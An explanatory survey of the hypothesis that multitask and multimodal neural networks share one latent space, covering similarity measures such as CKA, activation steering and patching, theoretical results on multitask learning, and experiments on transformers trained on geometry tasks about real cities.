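# Shared latent spaces in models trained on several tasks or modalities: the hypothesis and the evidence

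## What the hypothesis says and how it is tested

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step into an output. The space of possible activations at some point between input and output is called a latent space. Many networks now handle several tasks, or several kinds of data, called modalities, such as text, images and sound. The shared latent space hypothesis holds that such a network represents the same content in one shared space, whichever task or modality it comes from. The idea predates current systems. In Rich Caruana's work on multitask learning in the 1990s, one network learned several related tasks through a common hidden layer.

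A model that accepts both text and photographs might receive the word "dog" from one user and a photograph of a dog from another. The letters and the pixels have nothing in common, but according to the hypothesis, their activations become similar in some respect partway through the model, so that anything the later layers learned about dogs from text, such as that they bark, also applies to the photograph. A model could also work by keeping unrelated activations for written and pictured dogs and learning separately how to answer from each. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a trained model does, and "similar in some respect" must be defined much more precisely before anyone can test it.

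### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds something to it:

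$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The vector is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, and every later layer takes its input from the stream.

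Images also enter the model as tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer can classify images well if it receives them as a sequence of square patches. A typical vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, builds on this. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small trainable projector maps those vectors to the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes one sequence, with the image tokens before the text tokens, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes as $[\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_N, t_1, \dots, t_M]$.

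*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, processes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. The model divides the image into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and pools these 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens. These go through 34 layers alongside the text tokens, with 2,560 numbers per token. The photograph of the dog is therefore 256 points in a space of 2,560 dimensions, while the word is one or two points. Anyone comparing them must first reduce each input to a single vector, usually by averaging over its tokens or taking the last one.

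Other designs drop the separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, one of the models in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), feeds pixel patches straight to the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead uses a tokenizer to convert each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, and adds these codes to the text vocabulary. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, which the model learns both to take as input and to predict.

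In all these designs, image and text tokens pass through the same layers as vectors of the same length. This engineering choice does not settle the hypothesis, because a space of 2,560 dimensions has room for a model to keep visual information in some dimensions and verbal information in others. Elhage and colleagues point out that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, each work on a small subspace and can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. Yang and colleagues found that features for visually similar content cluster and activate together inside Gemma 3's language model, which they read as a sign that the model preserves a distinctly visual space.

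### One model trained jointly, or two trained apart

People often confuse two claims. The first is that a single model trained on several modalities forms one space for all of them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this claim in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. The second is that models with no training in common, such as a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text, end up with similar spaces. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

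Evidence that separately trained models arrange concepts similarly does little to show that a jointly trained model uses the same coordinates for different modalities, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a vision model and a language model arrange the same thousand concepts identically, except that one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. This pair would fit the claim about separate training very well. Yet adding the language model's vector for "dog" to the vision model's activations would not have a meaningful effect, because the coordinates mean different things and the two models probably have different numbers of them. A jointly trained model might use the same coordinates for both modalities because its training rewarded that, even if separately trained models never resembled each other.

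Many vision-language models fall between these cases. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3's vision encoder is a version of SigLIP, already trained to match images with captions, and Google kept it frozen while training the rest of the model. If Gemma 3's middle layers represent images and matching text similarly, the cause could be the joint training or the encoder's earlier training on captions. A model trained from scratch on images and text gives clearer evidence because it has no pretrained encoder.

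### Four senses of "shared"

Even within one model, "shared" can mean four things:

- Relative alignment: matched items from two modalities, such as the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog, are closer to each other than mismatched items are.
- Common region: matched items lie near each other in absolute terms, so words and photographs mix.
- Common direction: the same change in meaning moves the activation the same way in both modalities, wherever each modality lies.
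- Common mechanism: the same model components do the same work for both modalities.

Relative alignment and a common direction can both hold with no common region at all. Two dimensions and four points are enough to see it:

| | Word | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Car | (3, −2) | (−3, −2) |

The word "dog" is 6 units from the photograph of the dog and about 7.2 from the photograph of the car, so relative alignment holds. Going from dog to car means moving by (0, −4) among both the words and the photographs, so the direction is exactly the same. But the word "dog" is only 4 units from the word "car", closer than it is to the photograph of the dog, and a vertical line through zero separates all the text from all the images. We cannot infer the mechanism from the coordinates, since the position of a vector does not show which components produced it or which will use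 it.

Relative alignment also guarantees less about directions than this tidy case suggests. Write $w$ for word vectors and $p$ for photograph vectors. If each word is closer to its own photograph than to the other one, adding up the squared distances gives

$$(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{car}}) \cdot (p_{\text{dog}} - p_{\text{car}}) > 0$$

which requires only that the two changes of meaning point less than 90 degrees apart. An angle of 80 degrees would pass. A finding of relative alignment is therefore weak grounds for expecting a direction found in text to work on images.

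Real models show this kind of separation, called the modality gap. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined CLIP and SigLIP, pairs of encoders trained to place an image and its caption close together. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, much like the horizontal axis above. In the toy case, subtracting each modality's average makes the words and photographs coincide. In real embeddings, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference in averages explains most of the gap but leaves part of the mismatch between the two distributions unexplained.

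### Measuring similarity

The commonest measure inside one model is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). On its own it is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues subtract a baseline at each layer, the average similarity of mismatched pairs:

$$\text{mean}\,\cos(\text{matched}) - \text{mean}\,\cos(\text{mismatched})$$

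In the four-point example, the matched cosine is −0.38 and the mismatched cosine is −1. The difference of 0.62 shows an alignment that the matched cosine alone would hide. But the subtraction discards the absolute level of similarity, which is what bears on whether the representations share a common region. A positive difference therefore supports only relative alignment.

Cosine similarity between a word and a photograph makes sense only if both vectors live in one space. For separately trained models, researchers compare relations among items instead: does the vision model treat the same items as similar that the language model does? Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, does so for all pairs of items at once. Put the vectors for $n$ items in the rows of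 a matrix $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, and subtract the average from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result equals the cosine between two tables, each listing how similar every item is to every other in one of the models. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors leaves it unchanged.

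The mutual nearest-neighbour score keeps only the question of who is near whom. For each item, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists, divide by $k$, and average over items. Let two models each place five items on a line. The language model puts dog at 0, cat at 1, wolf at 3, car at 8 and bus at 10. The vision model, for which dogs resemble wolves, puts wolf at 0, dog at 1, cat at 3, car at 8 and bus at 10. With $k = 2$:

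| Item | Neighbours in the language model | Neighbours in the vision model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2/2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2/2 |
| Wolf | cat, dog | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1/2 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1/2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. CKA for the same positions is 0.83. If car and bus sit ten times further out in the vision model, at 80 and 100, no neighbour list changes and the score stays at 0.8. But CKA rises to 0.93, because both models separate animals from vehicles, and that separation now outweighs the difference in where they place the wolf. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA depends on how one model's distances stretch relative to the other's, while neighbour overlap does not. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbours for roughly this reason, remarking that the exact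 similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much.

A score of 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement occurs by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that two unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for five items and two neighbours. With the 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours that Huh and colleagues used, this chance level falls to about 0.01. CKA has a worse problem, since its chance level grows with the number of dimensions, so wider models can score higher without being more alike. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers further inflates both scores, especially for deeper models. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of items many times and find the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. They then replace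 the raw score $s$ with $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or with zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

By design, shifting or rotating all the photograph embeddings together changes neither CKA nor the neighbour score. Even with shuffling, both scores can therefore be high when there is a complete modality gap or when directions in the two modalities are unrelated.

### Editing activations

Similarity between representations is only correlational evidence that the model uses what they share. Image tokens might carry a "dog" direction that matches the text direction perfectly because the vision encoder was trained on captions, while the language model computes its answers from other dimensions. To test whether the model uses the matching direction, a researcher has to change the activation while keeping the input fixed and see whether the output changes. Any such change is a latent edit, and most experiments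 use one of two kinds.

Steering adds a direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

To get the steering vector $v$, researchers usually run the model on two inputs that differ in the concept being studied, such as "Good" and "Bad", and subtract one activation from the other at a chosen layer. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. To test whether modalities share a direction, they take $v$ from text and add it to image tokens. In the four-point example, the words give $v$ = (0, −4), and adding it once to the point for the dog photograph gives exactly the point for the car photograph. The modality gap does not affect this result, because the edit starts and ends among the image points.

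Activation patching replaces the activation outright. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$,

$$h'_{\ell,t}(\text{destination}) = h_{\ell,t}(\text{source})$$

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and records how far the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" move. Repeating this across layers and components shows where the model processes the landmark's identity. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the comparison does not detect anything that depends only on those facts.

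Patching from one modality into another is a stricter test than steering. Replacing the dog photograph's vector with the vector for the word "car" moves the activation to (3, −2), in the text region, where later layers may never have received an image token during training. The model may therefore have common directions even if such a patch fails.

The choice of source and destination also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply "dog" by itself, disabling one changes nothing, even though both normally supply it. Such backup components, which take over when another fails, complicate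 claims about a common mechanism, because a head that seems irrelevant to images may have had a substitute.

A successful edit can also be misleading. If $\alpha$ is large enough, it pushes activations far from anything the model normally produces, and almost any vector will then change the output, so a random vector of the same length is a useful control. A vector built from the word "car" may also just make the model more likely to write "car", whatever the picture shows. Finally, a patch tests only the difference between the two inputs used to make it. An experiment on dogs and cars can establish that a model uses a common direction for dogs and cars, but further experiments are needed to tell whether the same holds for colour, number or intent.

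## Theoretical arguments for a shared representation

In most models, the training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not favour one arrangement of activations over another that gives the same outputs. A theoretical argument for a shared space therefore has to show that a network needs one to do well on several tasks or modalities, or at least that training reaches a shared space more easily than separate ones.

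### Tasks that help each other

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives an early version of the argument, for tasks rather than modalities. It describes a network in which several tasks share a hidden layer, and each unit in that layer receives the sum of the corrections from all the tasks' outputs during training. If two tasks both depend on a feature of the input, such as the position of the middle of a road, the corrections from both push the hidden layer towards computing that feature.

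If the training labels for both tasks are noisy, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, the network gets two separate readings of the shared feature. Averaging two equally noisy readings halves the variance of the noise. A feature may also be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. In that case, the network can learn the feature in its hidden layer from the first task and use it for the second, which Caruana called eavesdropping.

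Training tasks together also affects which solution each one finds. In one experiment, Caruana built a task with two equally good solutions, A and B, and a second task with solutions A and C. Networks trained on both usually settled on A. He then changed the first task to strongly favour B. Nothing in the second task favoured A or C, but it now usually ended at C, which was not a solution to the first task. So joint training can also push tasks away from a solution they could have shared.

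Caruana's practical tests mostly favoured sharing. In a simulated driving problem, the main task was to predict the steering direction from a strip of 32 pixels, and eight extra tasks included locating the edges of the road and counting its lanes. The network trained on all nine tasks had a steering error 15.9% lower than the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. The advantage disappeared when he shuffled the extra labels among the images, so it had come from the content of those labels.

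He also examined a network trained on 120 small functions of six variables, each of the form "if A is above ½, output B, otherwise output C". He measured how sensitive each output was to each of the 64 hidden units. The more variables two functions had in common, the more they relied on the same units, while functions with none in common tended slightly to use different ones. This is evidence of a common mechanism, and the network was given no information about which functions were related.

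But the argument does not predict how much a network will share. The network can learn a small weight between a hidden unit and a task's output, so that the unit has little effect on that task. Caruana usually needed more hidden units to get the best performance as he added tasks. He listed the lack of a definition of "related" tasks among the field's most important open problems. Without one, it is hard to say in advance whether captioning photographs and answering questions about text should share much.

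### More tasks, larger models, simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect representations to converge as models grow. First, fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, since every added task or training example rules some out. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and they count ordinary training objectives as collections of tasks, since predicting the next word of arbitrary text requires many different skills. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to approximate it, so two large models should have more similar representations than two small ones. Third, networks that give identical outputs can still differ internally, but deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency strengthens with size.

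The first argument shows that the set of adequate representations shrinks, but it cannot shrink to a single set of coordinates. If a layer produces activations $h$ and the next layer multiplies them by weights $W$, then for any invertible matrix $M$, a network with activations $Mh$ and weights $WM^{-1}$ computes the same function, so it performs identically on every task, however many there are.

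The same difficulty arises within one multimodal model. The model could store a fact, such as that dogs bark, once for both words and photographs, or separately for each. If both versions give the same outputs, training on more tasks will not rule out either. Greater capacity does not help much, since a larger model also has more room for two copies. The case for sharing therefore rests mainly on simplicity. Storing a fact once is plausibly simpler, but the single copy is useful only if the model also learns to translate pixels and letters into a common form, which adds complexity. Where two modalities have little content in common, keeping them apart may be simpler.

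### How two modalities could yield the same similarities

Huh and colleagues also derive what the converged representation might be for an idealised world and a particular kind of learner. The world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a caption. Both conversions are deterministic and one-to-one, so different events always give different images and captions.

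The learner is contrastive: it receives two items and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair drawn from nearby moments consists of $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their separate probabilities. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs the learner sees are truly nearby pairs, Bayes' rule gives the log odds that a given pair is one of them:

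$$\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)} = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. The second term is a constant.

The learner has to produce this number as the dot product of two vectors, $f(a)\cdot f(b)$. With unlimited data and perfect training, it therefore reaches

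$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

A table of dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues, so not every table of numbers is a table of dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant $c$ exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that each event is much more likely to be followed by itself than it would be by chance.

The two modalities come in at the last step. Since each event has exactly one image and one caption, replacing events with images or with captions only relabels them. Two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two captions. An image learner $f_X$ and a text learner $f_Y$ therefore satisfy

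$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) - c_X = \text{PMI}(z_a,z_b) = f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b) - c_Y$$

where $x_a$ and $y_a$ are the image and caption of event $z_a$. Apart from a constant, both learners end with the same table of similarities.

Take a world with four equally common events: a brown dog, a white dog, a forest and a beach. Out of every 100 nearby pairs, in order, the numbers of each kind are:

| | Brown dog | White dog | Forest | Beach |
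|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 12 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| White dog | 2 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Forest | 8 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Beach | 3 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

By chance alone, every cell would contain 6.25. The PMI of the brown dog and the forest is log(8/6.25) = 0.25, and that of the brown dog and the beach is log(3/6.25) = −0.73. An image learner can reproduce the whole table in two dimensions by placing the brown dog at (0.83, 0.45), the white dog at (−0.83, −0.45), the forest at (0.83, −0.45) and the beach at (−0.83, 0.45), with $c$ = 0.24.

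If the captions are "brown dog", "white dog", "forest" and "beach", a text learner learns from the same table. Its arrangement may be a rotated copy of the image learner's, as with any two models trained separately. A rotation of 90 degrees puts "brown dog" at (−0.45, 0.83) and "forest" at (0.45, 0.83). All the dot products between captions are still correct, but the image of the brown dog is at right angles to its own caption and closer to the caption "forest". The derivation therefore predicts a CKA of 1 between the two learners but does not even guarantee relative alignment in common coordinates.

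If the writer captions both dogs "dog", the one-to-one step fails, because the text learner receives the sum of the two dogs' rows. The ordered pair ("dog", "forest") makes up 8 + 3 = 11 of every 100 pairs, against 12.5 expected by chance, so its PMI is −0.13. The figures for ("dog", "beach") are the same. The image learner must place the brown dog closer to the forest than to the beach, while the text learner must place "dog" equally close to both. More data or a larger model will not remove this difference, because each learner has correctly captured the statistics of its own data.

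Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something no image conveys. They suggest that the information two signals share caps how well their representations can align. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and found that longer captions aligned better with vision models. That result fits their suggestion, although longer captions also give the language model more words to average over.

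Colour is a favourable case, since a colour word and a patch of pixels convey much the same information. Using 20 colours, Huh and colleagues built one map from how often colours occur near each other in photographs and others from language models' embeddings of the colour words. The maps looked broadly alike and resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Before comparing the maps, they rotated, shifted, rescaled and, where necessary, flipped each one to fit the perceptual map. A test for common directions within one model could not use those adjustments.

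### What an optimal classifier must encode

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a stronger result for a narrower setting. It shows that a network that answers enough yes-or-no questions as well as possible must encode the variables the answers depend on.

The ground truth is a list of $D$ numbers, $x^*$. At each time step, random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction is added to $x^*$, and a fixed transformation scrambles this noisy reading before the network receives it. The transformation can be highly nonlinear, but it must map different readings to different inputs. Task $i$ is to decide whether $x^*$ lies on the positive side of a flat boundary, meaning $c_i\cdot x^* > b_i$. The vector $c_i$, called the normal, has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. An optimal network outputs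 the exact probability of "yes" for every task, given the readings so far.

After $t$ readings, the best estimate of $x^*$ is their average, $\mu$, with an uncertainty of $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ in each direction. The signed distance from $\mu$ to boundary $i$ is $k_i = c_i\cdot\mu - b_i$, and the probability of "yes" is

$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because $\Phi$ always increases, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance, $k_i = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i)$. The distances then locate $\mu$, much as distances from several phone masts locate a phone.

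With two variables and three boundaries, the calculation is short. Let $\sigma$ = 0.2 and let the network have seen four readings, so that $\sigma/\sqrt t$ = 0.1. Suppose it gives these answers:

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Is $x_1 > 0$? | 0.841 | 0.10 |
| Is $x_2 > 0$? | 0.309 | −0.05 |
| Is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0$? | 0.579 | 0.02 |

The first two rows give $\mu = (0.10, −0.05)$. The third row is consistent with this, since 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. The network computed these probabilities from its activations, so the activations must contain enough information to calculate $\mu$.

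Any two of the three questions would be enough to determine $\mu$. A single question would leave $\mu$ anywhere along a line parallel to its boundary. Three questions about $x_1$ with different thresholds would do the same, because their boundaries have parallel normals. The theorem therefore requires at least as many tasks as variables, and boundary normals that span the whole space.

It also requires noise. Without noise, an optimal network would output 1, 0 and 1 with complete confidence. Those outputs would identify which of the six wedges formed by the three boundaries in the plane contains $x^*$, but not where in the wedge it lies.

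In most classifiers, $\mu$ is approximately a linear function of the last activations. These classifiers compute a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function so close to $\Phi$ that the two nearly cancel. If the boundaries are random and far outnumber the variables, the directions used to read out the variables also become perpendicular. In the example, they are about 109 degrees apart in the space of the three weighted sums. Adding a fourth boundary with normal (0.8, −0.6) would make the angle exactly 90 degrees.

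Real networks are not optimal, but Vafidis and colleagues show that if a network's errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the resulting error in $\mu$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. A more serious restriction for multimodal models is that the proof works backwards from the outputs, so it guarantees the approximately linear form only in the last state before the answers. Earlier layers must also carry the information, but they may carry it in a form that no single direction captures, and researchers usually edit the middle layers.

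### Tests in trained networks

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on such tasks with two variables and 20 readings per trial. They then froze the networks, fitted a linear decoder to predict $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the activations in three quadrants of the plane, and tested it on the fourth. The median $r^2$ was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted on all four quadrants. The directions learned from three quadrants therefore worked almost as well in the fourth.

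The same held for small GPT-2-type transformers with one layer and eight attention heads. Across the numbers of variables tested, decoding was poor with fewer tasks than variables and almost perfect once there were as many tasks as variables. The transformers' directions were also perpendicular from that point on, while the recurrent networks needed many more tasks than variables for their directions to be perpendicular. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional sheet of stable states in which the other networks stored their estimates.

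Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already found a similar result in networks without memory or noise. They scrambled five variables into an input of nearly 200 effective dimensions and trained networks on random linear classifications of the original five. When trained on one task, the network's representation encoded little more than the answer. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on half the space was over 90% correct on the other half, and with nine, a decoder for the variables' exact values exceeded an $r^2$ of 0.8.

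Their explanation works without noise. In a simplified version of the network, the loss is lowest when the representation is a linear transformation of the correct answers. The answers to $P$ tasks about $D$ variables vary in roughly $\min(P, D)$ dimensions, so training strengthens a component with about that many dimensions. The representation is therefore likely to preserve the layout of the variables, but unlike the theorem, this argument does not guarantee it.

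The result depends on training with tasks whose answers vary in a regular way with the variables. Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks that divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to one of two classes at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the variables, since one cell's class gives no information about the next cell's. But networks trained on 15 linear tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still represented the variables well, so a minority of linear tasks was enough.

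Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on three datasets of artificial images, using ten smooth but nonlinear tasks generated from the factors that defined each image. Networks that shared one encoder across all ten tasks separated these factors better than single-task networks did on almost every measure. It was unclear whether this separation improved performance, and the results differed between datasets.

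All these networks had to answer every question about every input. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to answer only one of two questions at a time, depending on a cue. The questions were whether $x_1$ exceeded $x_2$ and whether their sum exceeded zero. Although the two normals span the plane, the network tracked the difference in one region of its activation space and the sum in another, and the researchers could no longer decode $x_1$ and $x_2$. This does not contradict the theorem, because the network never output both distances together.

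A cue telling the network which task to prepare for seems to matter more than the number of labels per example. In one variant, Johnston and Fusi labeled each training example for only one task but did not give the network this cue. It still recovered the variables, although it needed 11 tasks instead of 8 to pass 90%, and 14 instead of 9 for the exact values.

Language models resemble the cued network in that a prompt usually specifies one task. The image tokens in a vision-language model may be an exception. If the image comes before the question and tokens cannot use information from later ones, the image tokens have to be useful for any question that might follow. The pressure towards a general representation should therefore be stronger at the image tokens than at the tokens after the question. The transformers in the next section, trained on seven tasks over one map of cities, provide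 more direct evidence of how separate tasks affect shared variables.

### Sparse tasks and individual variables

A network that encodes every variable linearly may still mix them. If the variables are an animal's size and tameness, one coordinate might hold their sum and another their difference. A linear output layer can undo the mixing, so mixed and unmixed encodings give the same predictions, and ordinary training does not favor either. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that one can remove this ambiguity if each task depends on only a few variables.

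Suppose some tasks depend only on size and others only on tameness. If the representation has a separate coordinate for each, every task's head (its output weights) needs only one coordinate. If the coordinates are instead the sum and difference of size and tameness, every head needs both, since size, for example, is (sum + difference)/2. If training limits each head to as many coordinates as its task has relevant variables, only the representation with separate coordinates can fit the data perfectly.

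Let $f(x)$ be the true variables and $\hat f(x)$ the learned representation. By the theorem, $\hat f(x) = DPf(x)$, where $P$ reorders the variables and $D$ rescales each one. A result that determines a representation up to some harmless change is called an identifiability result. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, whose weights vary enough that no fixed mixture of variables could replace the variables themselves. For each variable, there must also be tasks that do not use it but together use all the others. The variables may be correlated, which many earlier results did not allow.

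Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version on synthetic images of coloured shapes, replacing the strict limit on the heads with a penalty for using many coordinates. The method recovered the variables even when they were strongly correlated, while a competing method that assumed independent variables did much worse on the correlated data. The theorem does not show that an ordinary multimodal model, trained without this penalty and free to use every coordinate in its output layer, will separate its variables in the same way.

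### The same variables from two kinds of input

These results concern tasks that depend on the same set of variables. Suppose a model's text tasks depend on size and tameness, while its image tasks depend on position and lighting. The network can satisfy the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues by encoding all four variables, even if text and images share none of them.

Suppose instead that both depend on size and tameness. The theorem then applies once to text inputs and once to images, and guarantees that the network can encode both variables in each case. It does not guarantee that the network encodes them the same way. Consider a last layer with four coordinates:

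| | Activation for size 0.10 and tameness −0.05 |
|---|---|
| Text input | (0.10, −0.05, 0, 0) |
| Image input | (0, 0, 0.10, −0.05) |

The output layer adds the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth, and computes its answers from the two sums. It answers every question equally well for text and images, but an increase in size moves the activation along (1, 0, 0, 0) for text and along the perpendicular direction (0, 0, 1, 0) for images. The components that produced the text and image activations may also be entirely separate.

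Using the same output layer for both modalities forces some agreement. If a text and an image should produce the same probabilities, the weighted sums from which the output layer computes them must be equal, so the two activations can differ only in ways that do not affect those sums. In the example, the sums are 0.10 and −0.05 for both the text and the image. But this constraint applies only to the part of the last layer's activations that the output layer uses. Caruana's mechanisms and a preference for simple solutions could produce more overlap in earlier layers, especially in a network too small to represent everything twice, but none of these results proves that they will.

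In the same example, steering the image activation by adding the text direction for size, (1, 0, 0, 0), would change the answer exactly as a larger animal would, because the output layer adds the first and third coordinates. This would work even though no image moves the activation in that direction. Successful steering from text to images is therefore evidence that later parts of a model respond to the text direction for both text and image inputs. Establishing a common direction in the sense used here also requires measuring how the activations change when the image changes.

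## Seven tasks over one map of cities

The theorems on multitask learning assume optimal or simplified networks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied the same question in small transformers trained, like language models, to predict text. The text consists of answers to seven kinds of geometry question about real cities. Each city has only two underlying variables, its coordinates, so Park could check exactly how well a model had recovered them.

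The world contains 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park flattened the globe by multiplying longitude and latitude by ten, gave each city a random ID below 10,000, and generated a million examples of each task. A typical example is `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, meaning that two cities are 769 units apart, or 76.9 degrees on the flat map. The model reads this one character at a time. It never receives coordinates, and the IDs contain no geographic information, so it can only place a city by learning how that city relates to others.

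The tasks differ in how tightly they pin down the map:

| Task | Question | Changes to the map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, resizing |
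| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Shifting, resizing |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Anything that preserves areas, including shears |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | All of the above, and stretching |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | All of the above, and stretching |

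A model that answers only compass questions could work from a map of any size, and adding distance questions fixes the size. This is a small example of the multitask scaling hypothesis. But the constraints in the table apply only to the map a model must be able to work out from its activations, and the activations themselves can have a quite different shape.

The transformers have six layers and represent each token with 128 numbers. To get one vector per city, Park gave a model the name of a task and a city's identifier, and joined the residual stream vectors at the identifier's last digit and at the punctuation mark after it. Most of the results use the vectors after layer 5.

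### One task at a time

Park first trained separate models on each task, with three random seeds (different starting weights) per task. Models trained on the distance task arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on the angle task spread them over a curved sheet. The compass task produced regional clusters, and the inside task produced a diffuse cloud. CKA between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and models trained on the same task sometimes differed considerably between seeds.

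Yet in almost every case, Park could recover the cities' coordinates with a linear probe, which predicts a known quantity as a weighted sum of activations. Park fitted the probe to 3,250 cities and tested it on 1,250 others. Its $r^2$ eventually came close to 1 for every task except crossing, which the models failed to learn when trained on it alone. A probe uses only the directions that carry the coordinates, so probes can reach a high $r^2$ on two models that differ in most of what they represent.

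Models trained on distances were the least similar to the rest, even though distances constrain the map more than most of the other tasks do. Evidently, how much a task reveals about the world does not determine the geometry a network uses to solve it.

### Several tasks at once

Models trained on two tasks were much more alike. After layer 5, CKA was always above 0.84 between models trained on different pairs of tasks, and at least 0.89 between models trained on the same pair with different seeds. The similarity also held between models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on inside and perimeter, so shared training tasks cannot account for it. Averaged over models with no task in common, CKA in layers 4 to 6 levelled off near 0.85 for two and three tasks, while CKA in layer 3 kept rising.

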